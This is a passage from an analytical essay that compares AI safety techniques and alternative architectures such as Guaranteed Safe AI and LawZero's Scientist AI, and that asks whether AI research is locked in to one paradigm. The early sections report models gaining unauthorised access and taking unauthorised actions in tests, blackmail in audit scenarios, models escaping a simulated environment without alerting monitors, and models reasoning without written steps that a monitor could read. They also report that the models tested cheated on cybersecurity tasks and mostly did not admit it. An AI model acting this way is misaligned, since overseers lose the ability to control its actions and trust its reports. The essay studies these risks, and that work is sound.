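Three days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another in which a model took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic blamed its operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both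 faults in documents about earlier models, so knowing about them had not been enough to remove them.

In these incidents, the testers ran the models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore evidence about what training achieves by itself, not about how well the full set of protections works.

### Visible reasoning is becoming less informative

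A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can only catch what the model writes down, so it misses any steps the model completes without writing them. Difficult plans used to require written reasoning, which gave monitors a good chance of detecting them.

To measure how far this is changing, the AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any steps. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the comparison had solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and mathematics may not be typical of the planning that worries safety researchers.

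Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative to monitors than its predecessor's.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined two abilities that make models harder to monitor: reasoning without written steps and controlling what the written steps contain. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning can increase control over the written steps, as can training on other models' text. The team calls these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that models will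 become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The conclusion is a particular problem for the argument in favour of existing techniques, because the basic aim of the current paradigm is better text prediction. The progress that makes models more useful therefore also weakens one of the main ways of supervising them. Some new architectures could also weaken this form of supervision.

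Opinion on monitoring changed quickly in 2026. In March OpenAI judged that models' control over their written reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It had found that this control fell when a model reasoned for longer or received more training after its initial stage. In May the institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a forecast that drew on 25 interviews with experts. By December the institute's tests showed that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

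Monitors that see only a model's actions also have trouble. The institute told models to try to leave a weakly protected simulated environment. According to the Phoenix article, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model scored 32%, so the rate has not risen with every new model. Mythos 5.2, tested in a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

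AISI judges in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse without intervention.

One candidate is interpretability research, which examines the numbers inside a network to work out what it is doing. Lindsey's team used to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could help within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that directly check a model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Both teams have in effect accepted the argument from delay within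 their own field, and put less effort into slower research that might have provided a more general solution.

### Do safety techniques improve with use?

Some safety techniques have made progress on a fixed problem, comparable to the progress that made solar panels cheaper as factories produced more of them. Each improvement in solar panels lasted because sunlight does not become harder to capture as the industry grows. Experts at the AI Security Institute needed only minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models, but several hours for the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute tested still had some weakness. The added protection is useful against casual users, but a determined group could spend several hours looking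 for a way round it.

Developers also learn from use, much as manufacturers do. Anthropic found the blackmail problem by auditing a model, traced it to a gap in the training, and used what it learned on every later model, starting with Claude Opus 4.5. A developer with no users and no working product would have had less chance to learn this.

But new models also make harm harder to prevent, so safety improves overall only if the techniques improve fast enough to compensate. Suppose better training halves the share of tasks in which a model attempts something harmful, from 2% to 1%, but the new model is also more capable, so its monitor misses 45% of these attempts instead of 15%. The share of tasks with undetected harm then rises from 0.3% to 0.45%. If customers also give the new model ten times as many tasks, the number of undetected harmful actions rises 15-fold.

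Models are improving very fast. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks, a tenfold increase in a year. They also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure because evaluators keep needing longer and harder tasks.

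Evaluations can become less informative with use. A developer who trains a model on a published test can no longer learn much from its score, as happened with the blackmail scenarios. Models also increasingly recognise tests. The Phoenix article reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. This does not prove that it would have behaved differently outside the test, but a good result is less reassuring if the model may have known it was being tested.

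The institute also tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking a model what it did is therefore not a reliable check.

Existing techniques could work fairly well today and still not be enough later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In the energy argument, this would be like finding that wind farms work well now but may fail in the year of the deadline.

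### What remains unmeasured

Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail scenarios and others like them, but this does not show that its failure rate is zero. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Across a million tasks a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss situations in which the model would take harmful action.

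It is also unclear how well several techniques work together. DeepMind relies on "defence in depth", in which one layer catches what another misses. If training leaves a 1% chance of harmful behaviour and a monitor misses 10% of such cases, the chance of harmful behaviour getting through is 0.1%, provided that the two failures are unrelated. But if the cases that survive training are also the hardest to spot, the figure could be close to 1%. Testing each layer separately cannot show how closely the failures are related.

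The institute's evidence on written reasoning is similarly limited. It comes from tests in which researchers told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning, and the institute gives no figure for how often models do so in ordinary use. The problem could be much smaller than these tests suggest, or it could already be affecting the results of other tests.

Safety also has no unit like the kilowatt-hour. Economists can calculate how much the price of solar electricity falls each time the industry doubles in size, but nobody can calculate a similar trend in the price of avoiding a disaster that has not happened. In the energy argument, *a* was the carbon dioxide avoided per pound spent on wind. For AI safety techniques, the equivalent of *a* is unknown, and it may shrink as models improve.

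## Alternative architectures proposed as safer, and how ready they are

Today's safety techniques may become less effective as models improve, but that justifies funding an alternative only if a good one exists. Two proposals have safety as their main purpose. Guaranteed Safe AI would let a system act only when a mathematical argument shows that the action is acceptable. Scientist AI would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Researchers pursue other designs, including the world-model systems that Yann LeCun advocates, because they expect these designs to be more capable than language models, and any improvement in safety would be a by-product.

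### Proving that a system will stay within limits

Testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose a framework with three components:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
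- A **safety specification** defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump at a reservoir that overflows above 100 units. In the world model, up to 10 units of water flow in each hour, and the pump can remove up to 12. The specification requires the level to be 100 or less at the end of every hour. A checker allows a pump setting only if the level would still be 100 or less after the largest possible inflow.

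| Level now | Proposed pump setting | Worst level after an hour | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 70 | Allow |
| 95 | 3 | 102 | Block |
| 95 | 5 | 100 | Allow |
| 100 | 12 | 98 | Allow |

The proof has two steps. First, any setting that passes the check keeps the level at 100 or below for the next hour, whatever the inflow. Second, some setting always passes, because running the pump at full power from a level of 100 leaves at most 98. A reservoir that starts at 100 or below will therefore never overflow under any sequence of inflows, which testing could not establish.

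To keep this guarantee, the system sometimes pumps more than it needs to. For example, the checker blocks a setting of 3 at a level of 95, even though most hours may bring much less than 10 units.

The proof holds whatever kind of AI system proposes the settings. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build that system, which could be one of today's neural networks. Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore partly an alternative architecture and partly a safety technique that developers could apply to existing models.

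### A correct proof about the wrong world

Now suppose a storm brings 14 units in an hour. The level was 95 and the checker had allowed a setting of 5, so the reservoir reaches 104. The proof was correct, but it relied on a mistaken world model.

A more cautious world model makes a guarantee more believable but harder to obtain. Suppose an engineer changed the model to allow inflows of up to 14 units. A pump that removes 12 couldn't keep up with an endless storm of 14, so no controller would pass. The engineer would need a bigger pump, a limit in the model on how long storms can last, or a specification that tolerates a small chance of flooding.

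Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the world model weakens a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof will meet its specification over *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the reservoir model has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong in any hour, the guarantee for a full year is 42%. If the chance is one in a million, the guarantee is 99%. The proof is the same in both cases, and only evidence about rainfall can show which figure applies.

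The main technical objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and that every other safety method also depends on assumptions about the world, while a world model at least makes those assumptions visible. They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because any AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need one.

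That last argument implies that a dangerous AI system would contain an accurate model, but not that people could extract it, understand it and write it in a form that a verifier can use. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest treating people like the inflow in the example, by listing everything people might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. But people can do a great many things, and allowing for more of them in the model reduces what anyone can prove.

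Specifications become harder to write in the same way. A maximum water level is a single number, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice.

### Proofs written by machines

The labour needed for proofs used to be an obstacle even where the world model was simple. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, describes the change in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. It took about 27 person-years to prove the correctness of the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900.

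AI models now do some of this work. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications in three proof languages, off-the-shelf models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one language, but only 44% and 27% in the other two. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. The new version is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and the team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

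The AI system that writes a proof does not have to be trustworthy, because checking a proof is quick and mechanical even when finding it is hard. A working checker will reject a wrong proof, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. Dalrymple told ARIA that such checkers are also harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a program has to be correct in every case, not only those the tester thought of.

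Even so, someone has to decide what to prove. A program that stored every file unchanged would satisfy the property proved for zlib, because it would always return the original file, but it wouldn't compress anything. ARIA expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will need to focus on checking specifications and assumptions.

Machine-written proofs have made verification much more practical for software. A program's world model consists mostly of the definition of a programming language and the behaviour of a chip, which engineers already know in detail. They lack comparable knowledge of how a hospital or an economy behaves, and better proof-writing software cannot supply it.

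### What ARIA is building

ARIA originally hoped to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in the physical economy behind a "gatekeeper", a checker like the one at the reservoir. It wanted this demonstration to persuade governments and companies that the most powerful systems should operate only behind gatekeepers. By May 2026 it had concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Developers were also openly releasing risky models, which ARIA's plan had assumed might not happen.

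The November 2025 decision to stop funding specialised AI systems was part of a larger change. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for those systems to its mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let existing ones finish. In one of these, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. A further £22 million is going to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

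The best demonstrations of verification so far are of conventional software. Between 2012 and 2017, an American military programme built verified flight-control software, including some for a helicopter with people on board, and expert attackers could not break into the software. No general-purpose AI system has a comparable guarantee, so ARIA's current work supports the claim that AI can help secure software more strongly than the claim that anyone can prove an AI system safe.

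The work also depends on today's models, and ARIA lists as an open question whether it can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. Successful verification could also create a new hazard, because ARIA wants AI to operate where people now have to supervise every step. If a world model were wrong, fewer people would be watching. ARIA's plans include monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. At the reservoir, a monitor would detect the 14-unit inflow, but perhaps not before the flood.

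### A system that predicts without pursuing goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, leads work on a different design at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded in June 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger of current systems to how developers train them. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for results may learn to deceive people or seek power to achieve those results. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes increasing a system's intelligence while limiting both its goals and its means of acting on the world.

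The design centres on the Predictor, a neural network that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but only of which words come next.

The training data has to separate facts from claims. If a company announces that its product is safe, the dataset records only that the company made the announcement on a certain date. The Predictor has to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

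Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all such products are safe, and that companies call their product safe 95% of the time when it is and 90% of the time when it is not. A company's claim should then raise the probability that its product is safe only from 50% to 51%. If an independent laboratory passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, a pass should raise that probability from 50% to 90%. A system that only imitates text could repeat the company's claim because companies make it so often.

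For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might matter. If asked whether a bridge will need major repairs within five years, it might generate the statement that the bridge's steel is corroding, to which the Predictor assigns a probability of 30%. If the chance of repairs is 90% with corrosion and 10% without, the answer is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%. An engineer who disagrees with that answer can examine the 30% estimate, which is harder to do with a single number from a neural network.

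### Keeping the Predictor from steering events

Even a system that only makes predictions could learn to influence the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil. If training rewarded the Predictor when its predictions came true after people had heard them, it might also learn to influence outcomes to match its predictions.

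LawZero's answer is a training rule called consequence-invariance. Developers score the Predictor only against a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens because of its answers can affect the score. Developers also cannot choose between two versions by checking which made better forecasts after release. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks, but training never rewards it for causing one effect rather than another.

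The system would also use this ability to forecast effects to guard against misuse. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before releasing that estimate, a separate program uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of serious harm if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. If the probability of harm when the user sees it is 30%, the program withholds the estimate.

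The same check could supervise an ordinary AI agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the likely consequences, and other parts of the system would use the forecast when deciding whether to allow the installation. *AI Safety* still recommends independent verification and operational controls around the Predictor.

In the formal version, the program compares the odds of harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Raising the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in ten million multiplies the odds by 100, whereas raising it from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5. A threshold between 1.5 and 100 would block the first action and allow the second, even though the second adds far more risk. Designers would need to choose the baseline and threshold carefully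 for each kind of harm.

### How strong is the safety argument?

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical case for the design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that, under certain assumptions,

probability of training a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group whose members fit the training target equally well, before training makes some more likely than others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

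The reason to expect a small *R* is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan needs the Predictor to underestimate risk on 20 separate questions, each with a 10% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10²⁰. But a single network answers all the questions, and a distorted representation of danger could cause all 20 errors, which would make the chance closer to one in ten. Bengio and colleagues argue that both *R* and *C* should be small, but they do not measure either for a trained system.

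Critics may worry that a goal-seeking process could develop inside the network without anyone training for it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either appear in the Explainer's reasoning or cause a sustained pattern of errors, which the training penalises. They acknowledge that the network might contain beliefs it cannot express in words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepted that the system might withhold knowledge but argued that people could trust it when it expressed high confidence.

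The theorem leaves out several dangers that matter in practice:

- deliberate misuse
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- inputs designed to trick the system
- interactions between several Predictors
- AI agents built on top of a Predictor

The last omission matters because the design is meant to be useful to agents. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the guarantee covers only the Predictor itself, and that keeping it separate from goal-seeking software depends on governance rather than on a property of the system. Someone who stole the Predictor without the program that screens its answers could ask about the toxin and receive the 55% estimate. Anyone with access could wrap it in code that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal and then takes that action.

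LawZero intends to go beyond the bare Predictor. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio thinks the same Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Three months later, LawZero said in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its formal argument did not by itself cover such systems and that it was working on them.

### What LawZero has built

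LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check*, an admiring magazine feature by Be Giant. They would initially be used to check the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini. The rest of the design depends on a step that separates facts from claims, but the July paper gives only requirements for that step, not a finished method. The experiments on LawZero's *Research* page include tests of whether existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. These tests are useful safety research, but they do not demonstrate Scientist AI.

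Funding has grown faster than the evidence. LawZero had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In September 2026, Canada and Germany agreed to provide up to $300 million (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*). That should pay for a serious test of the idea, including the measurements missing from the July paper.

LawZero argues that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety because the two reinforce each other. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues went further in 2025 and predicted that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, because its training has a single best solution that larger runs should approach more closely. If so, it would avoid the problem that makes today's models harder to monitor as they improve. But besides accuracy, customers pay for systems that write programs and carry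 out tasks, and the Predictor can do neither without extra software. It would also withhold some answers that people want, and generating explanations would take additional computation.

Wiblin reports that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late, because frontier models are advancing quickly and matching them is expensive. The same argument is made in energy against unproven reactors. It is strongest against using Scientist AI to replace today's systems. A guardrail does not need to match those systems at everything, but it does need to model an action well enough to predict the harm. If an agent writes software too complicated for the Predictor to analyse, the probability of harm it reports may correctly reflect its uncertainty and still be of little use.

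### Designs pursued for their capability

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) that LeCun still expects deep learning to play a part. The psychologist Gary Marcus expects deep learning to be combined with something else.

In LeCun's design, a network learns to predict how a scene will change, using a description that leaves out irrelevant detail. The system then uses the network to predict the results of possible actions and chooses the action that best meets its objectives. In 2025 Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories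 it had not seen. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the system is still far from being able to do a programmer's job.

LeCun argues that developers could make such a system safe by including limits among its objectives. These limits would have the same problems as the specifications in Guaranteed Safe AI, and the world model would be a neural network that people cannot easily inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues put trained black-box simulators near the bottom of their safety scale, one level above having no world model. The system would also explicitly plan to achieve objectives, which Bengio wants to avoid.

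Hybrid systems combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, a neural network proposes steps in a proof and the software Lean checks them. AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. The checking makes the proofs reliable, but it works only in fields where people can state precisely what counts as correct. Hybrids are also becoming less distinct from general-purpose models, which can now write Lean proofs without special training.

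Brain-like designs, which would copy the way the brain learns, are the least developed of the three, and no such system competes with language models. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in the 2025 essays *Foom & Doom* that they could be much more dangerous than language models. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, so they tend to behave somewhat like people. A brain-like system would learn by trial and error to pursue whatever its reward signal favoured. People have inborn social drives that make most of them care about others, but nobody knows how to write those drives into a program. Byrnes expects a brain-like system without them to pursue its goals ruthlessly. Byrnes also thinks it could run on modest hardware and go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly, leaving little time to respond.

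Byrnes's view that imitating people is a source of ordinary decency in AI conflicts with Bengio's argument that it is a source of dangerous drives. They could both be right if the effect depends on what a model imitates, as Anthropic's results with stories about well-behaved AI suggest. Both researchers distrust systems that learn mainly from rewards. Developers already use a lot of reward-based training on language models, so the difference that Byrnes describes may be shrinking as these models become more like the systems both researchers distrust.

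### How quickly a new paradigm could grow

Reactor delays are a poor guide to how long an AI paradigm would take to spread. Every reactor has to be built, which can take more than a decade even for an established type, whereas a company with a better way to train AI could use existing data centres.

Alexander expects that any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new AI paradigm could scale it up quickly, because these laboratories already have the computing power. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was invented in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time building up to larger systems.

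Alexander also estimates when one might appear, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. If language models have been the latest major advance for nine years, the probability that they still will be after another *t* years is 9 / (9 + *t*). This is 75% after three years, which leaves a 25% chance of a comparable advance by then. An advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of appearing within about five years.

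The estimate depends heavily on which advances count. Alexander's timeline also includes the training of models to reason step by step in 2024. If we start from that advance, the rule gives a 25% chance of a comparable one within eight months. The rule is a good reason not to assume that new paradigms are decades away, but it is too sensitive to the choice of advances to base a funding schedule on.

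Existing computing power also shortens only part of the wait. Developers must still find a method that works and gather evidence that the resulting system is safe. LawZero has not yet published a working method for preparing its training data. More computing power allows more tests, but it doesn't determine what a safety specification should contain or show which hazards are missing from a world model.

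A laboratory must also be willing to try the new method. Like Shah and colleagues, Alexander expects the leading laboratories to avoid that risk while language models keep improving, but thinks they would turn to alternatives they already know about if progress stopped. The search might take only a few months. A laboratory in that position would look for whatever restored progress, and it could have a very capable system of an unfamiliar kind before anyone had adapted today's tests and monitoring methods to it.

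## Whether AI research is locked in to one paradigm

If progress stopped, a laboratory could turn only to alternatives that somebody had kept working on. In Arthur's model, nobody keeps working on them, because each sale of the leading technology makes it a better choice for the next buyer. AI research has several possible sources of such increasing returns, but they do not all favour the same methods. Chips and software favour neural networks of almost any kind, whereas recent investment favours any method that needs a huge amount of computing power.

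### Chips made for one kind of arithmetic

The computer scientist Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good idea can look like a failure for decades if no existing machine suits it.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) notes that researchers had introduced many of the key concepts behind neural networks by the 1980s but could not use them at scale until the 2010s. By then manufacturers had developed graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games, and these chips happened to suit neural networks. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, a network that recognises images, on two GPUs. In the same year Google's DistBelief system used tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores.

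Chips have since become more specialised. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind explain on the blog Computer Architecture Today that AI chips are exceptionally good at multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). Researchers therefore turn problems into chains of matrix multiplications whenever they can. A method that can't be expressed this way has few chips to run on, and manufacturers have little reason to make chips for a method that nobody uses.

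Spiking neural networks, for example, save energy because their units, like brain cells, respond only when their inputs change. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) reports that researchers have known about these networks since the 1990s but never adopted them widely, largely because they run badly on standard hardware. The paper also describes another feature of brain cells that programmers could often copy by changing one line of code. Few people use that feature either, so hardware is not always the obstacle.

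Specialised chips would not hold back most of the designs proposed as safer. LawZero's Predictor is a neural network and could train on the same chips as ChatGPT, as could LeCun's world models. The program that checks proofs in Guaranteed Safe AI can run on an ordinary processor.

Chips could still favour one kind of neural network over another. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could lead the field to neglect text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. But researchers have some influence over chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for promising hardware before it is widely available, because that helps create a market for it.

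### Software, skills and data

The main software toolkits for neural networks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, exist largely to automate backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust each number in a network to reduce its errors. Anyone whose system learns in a different way has to build much of the equivalent software first.

Skills may take longer to replace than software. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that researchers have spent years refining their intuitions about how to make neural networks work. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) describes how institutions add to this problem across the sciences. Students spend years mastering existing methods, reviewers trained in those methods assess new ones, and funders want preliminary results, which are easier to get in an established field. Mabrok's examples come from fields such as physics and statistics,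 so they make lock-in plausible in AI but don't show that it has happened.

Individual researchers also have little reason to keep working on an alternative. They would bear the burden of that work, but if the leading approach failed, most of the benefit would go to the rest of the field.

Data creates a weaker form of lock-in. Klinger and colleagues describe a loop in which the success of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) attracted money to collect more data, which improved deep learning further. But the same text and video can train any system that learns from examples. LawZero will have to separate facts from claims in its training data, but other developers' years of work on language models do not make that harder. Only methods designed to learn from very little data gain nothing from this data, and they might suit fields such as education, where data is scarcer.

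### Benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems, can exaggerate the leading system's advantage. Fishman and Hancox-Li give the example of metric learning, in which a system learns to judge how similar two things are. After allowing for the growth in computing power, researchers found that the field had made very little progress over a decade. New methods had received more computing power and more careful tuning than the old methods they beat.

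Similarly, transformers took the lead from convolutional networks in image recognition, but convolutional networks became competitive again after engineers gave them some of the same design improvements. Part of the transformers' lead had come from better engineering that would have helped either kind of network.

A benchmark also rewards only what it measures, so a coding test would give LawZero's Predictor no credit for having no goals of its own. But a good score on a public benchmark makes a rival hard to ignore.

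### Three trillion dollars

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised to spend more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's is more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases of up to 30 years that have not yet begun.

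The total is only a rough measure of spending on AI. It includes consumer devices at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but leaves out existing leases and debts. The companies also report their commitments in different ways. The growth is also hard to measure because the earlier count in The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* did not include Oracle.

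Even so, the companies are making a very concentrated bet. Fortune (2026) observed in February that they were spending on more computing power for AI rather than on a mix of strategic bets. Much of the money is also hard to take back. According to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026), the companies had committed $1.09 trillion by August to leases that had not started.

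These contracts lock in large-scale computing more than they lock in any one design. A building with power and cooling can house many kinds of chip, and a GPU can train many kinds of neural network. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, makes a similar distinction. She argues that the industry has "locked into this large-scale AI paradigm" because companies with cloud computing businesses have dominated the laboratories. She adds that other ways of building AI need less power.

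Existing contracts also give a company less reason to want a cheaper rival design. Suppose a company owes $100 million a year for a data centre and its chips and pays another $20 million for electricity. If a new design does the same work with a tenth of the computing, the company saves only $18 million, because it still owes the $100 million. A newcomer with no contracts would spend $12 million instead of $120 million, saving $108 million. The established company could gain more by selling its spare capacity, but the price of computing would probably fall if everyone suddenly needed less of it.

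### Has research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure this directly. They used papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website for research that has not yet been peer reviewed. They started with almost 89,000 papers in four AI categories and added papers from other fields that used the same distinctive vocabulary. A program then grouped the words in the abstracts into more than 550 useful topics.

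The team measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends on how evenly the papers cover the topics, and Weitzman diversity depends on how different the topics are. Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the research by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

Suppose a field divides its papers equally between two topics. If the topics rarely appear together, so that the distance between them is 0.8, the field's diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. If they often appear together and the distance is 0.2, its diversity is 0.05.

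Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The pattern was broadly the same when the team selected papers or identified topics differently, although diversity declined in some versions.

This is weaker evidence of lock-in than it may seem, because one type of network applied to speech, medical scans and advertising would count as several topics. Topic diversity could therefore rise while the field converged on a single method, which is probably what happened after 2012.

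The measures also use shares of a field that was growing very fast, so a topic's share could fall while the number of papers on it rose.

Research involving companies was less diverse on every measure when the team compared random samples of 1,000 papers. Companies did relatively more work on language, vision and advertising, and less on symbolic methods, health and ethics. The comparison between individual organisations is less convincing. When the team compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each published, only two of the nine basic versions of the calculation showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The organisations with the narrowest research included Stanford and MIT as well as Google and Microsoft.

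Klinger and colleagues found that companies accounted for only about a tenth of participation in AI research, but their papers received roughly twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic and year. Companies may therefore influence what everyone else works on, but the researchers acknowledge that their study is descriptive and cannot show this.

Their data ends more than two years before ChatGPT. Transformers, originally designed for translation, have since spread much further. Fishman and Hancox-Li write that by 2022 transformers also led the main benchmarks for image classification and speech recognition. They call this a second wave of unification, after deep learning displaced other methods around 2015. Repeating the study today would show whether topics had narrowed further, but would still miss any research that companies keep secret.

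### Judging a rival that nobody has developed

Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that researchers can only find out whether another approach would work better by putting similar time and energy into it. Until then, a rival approach may perform poorly more because it has been neglected than because the idea is flawed.

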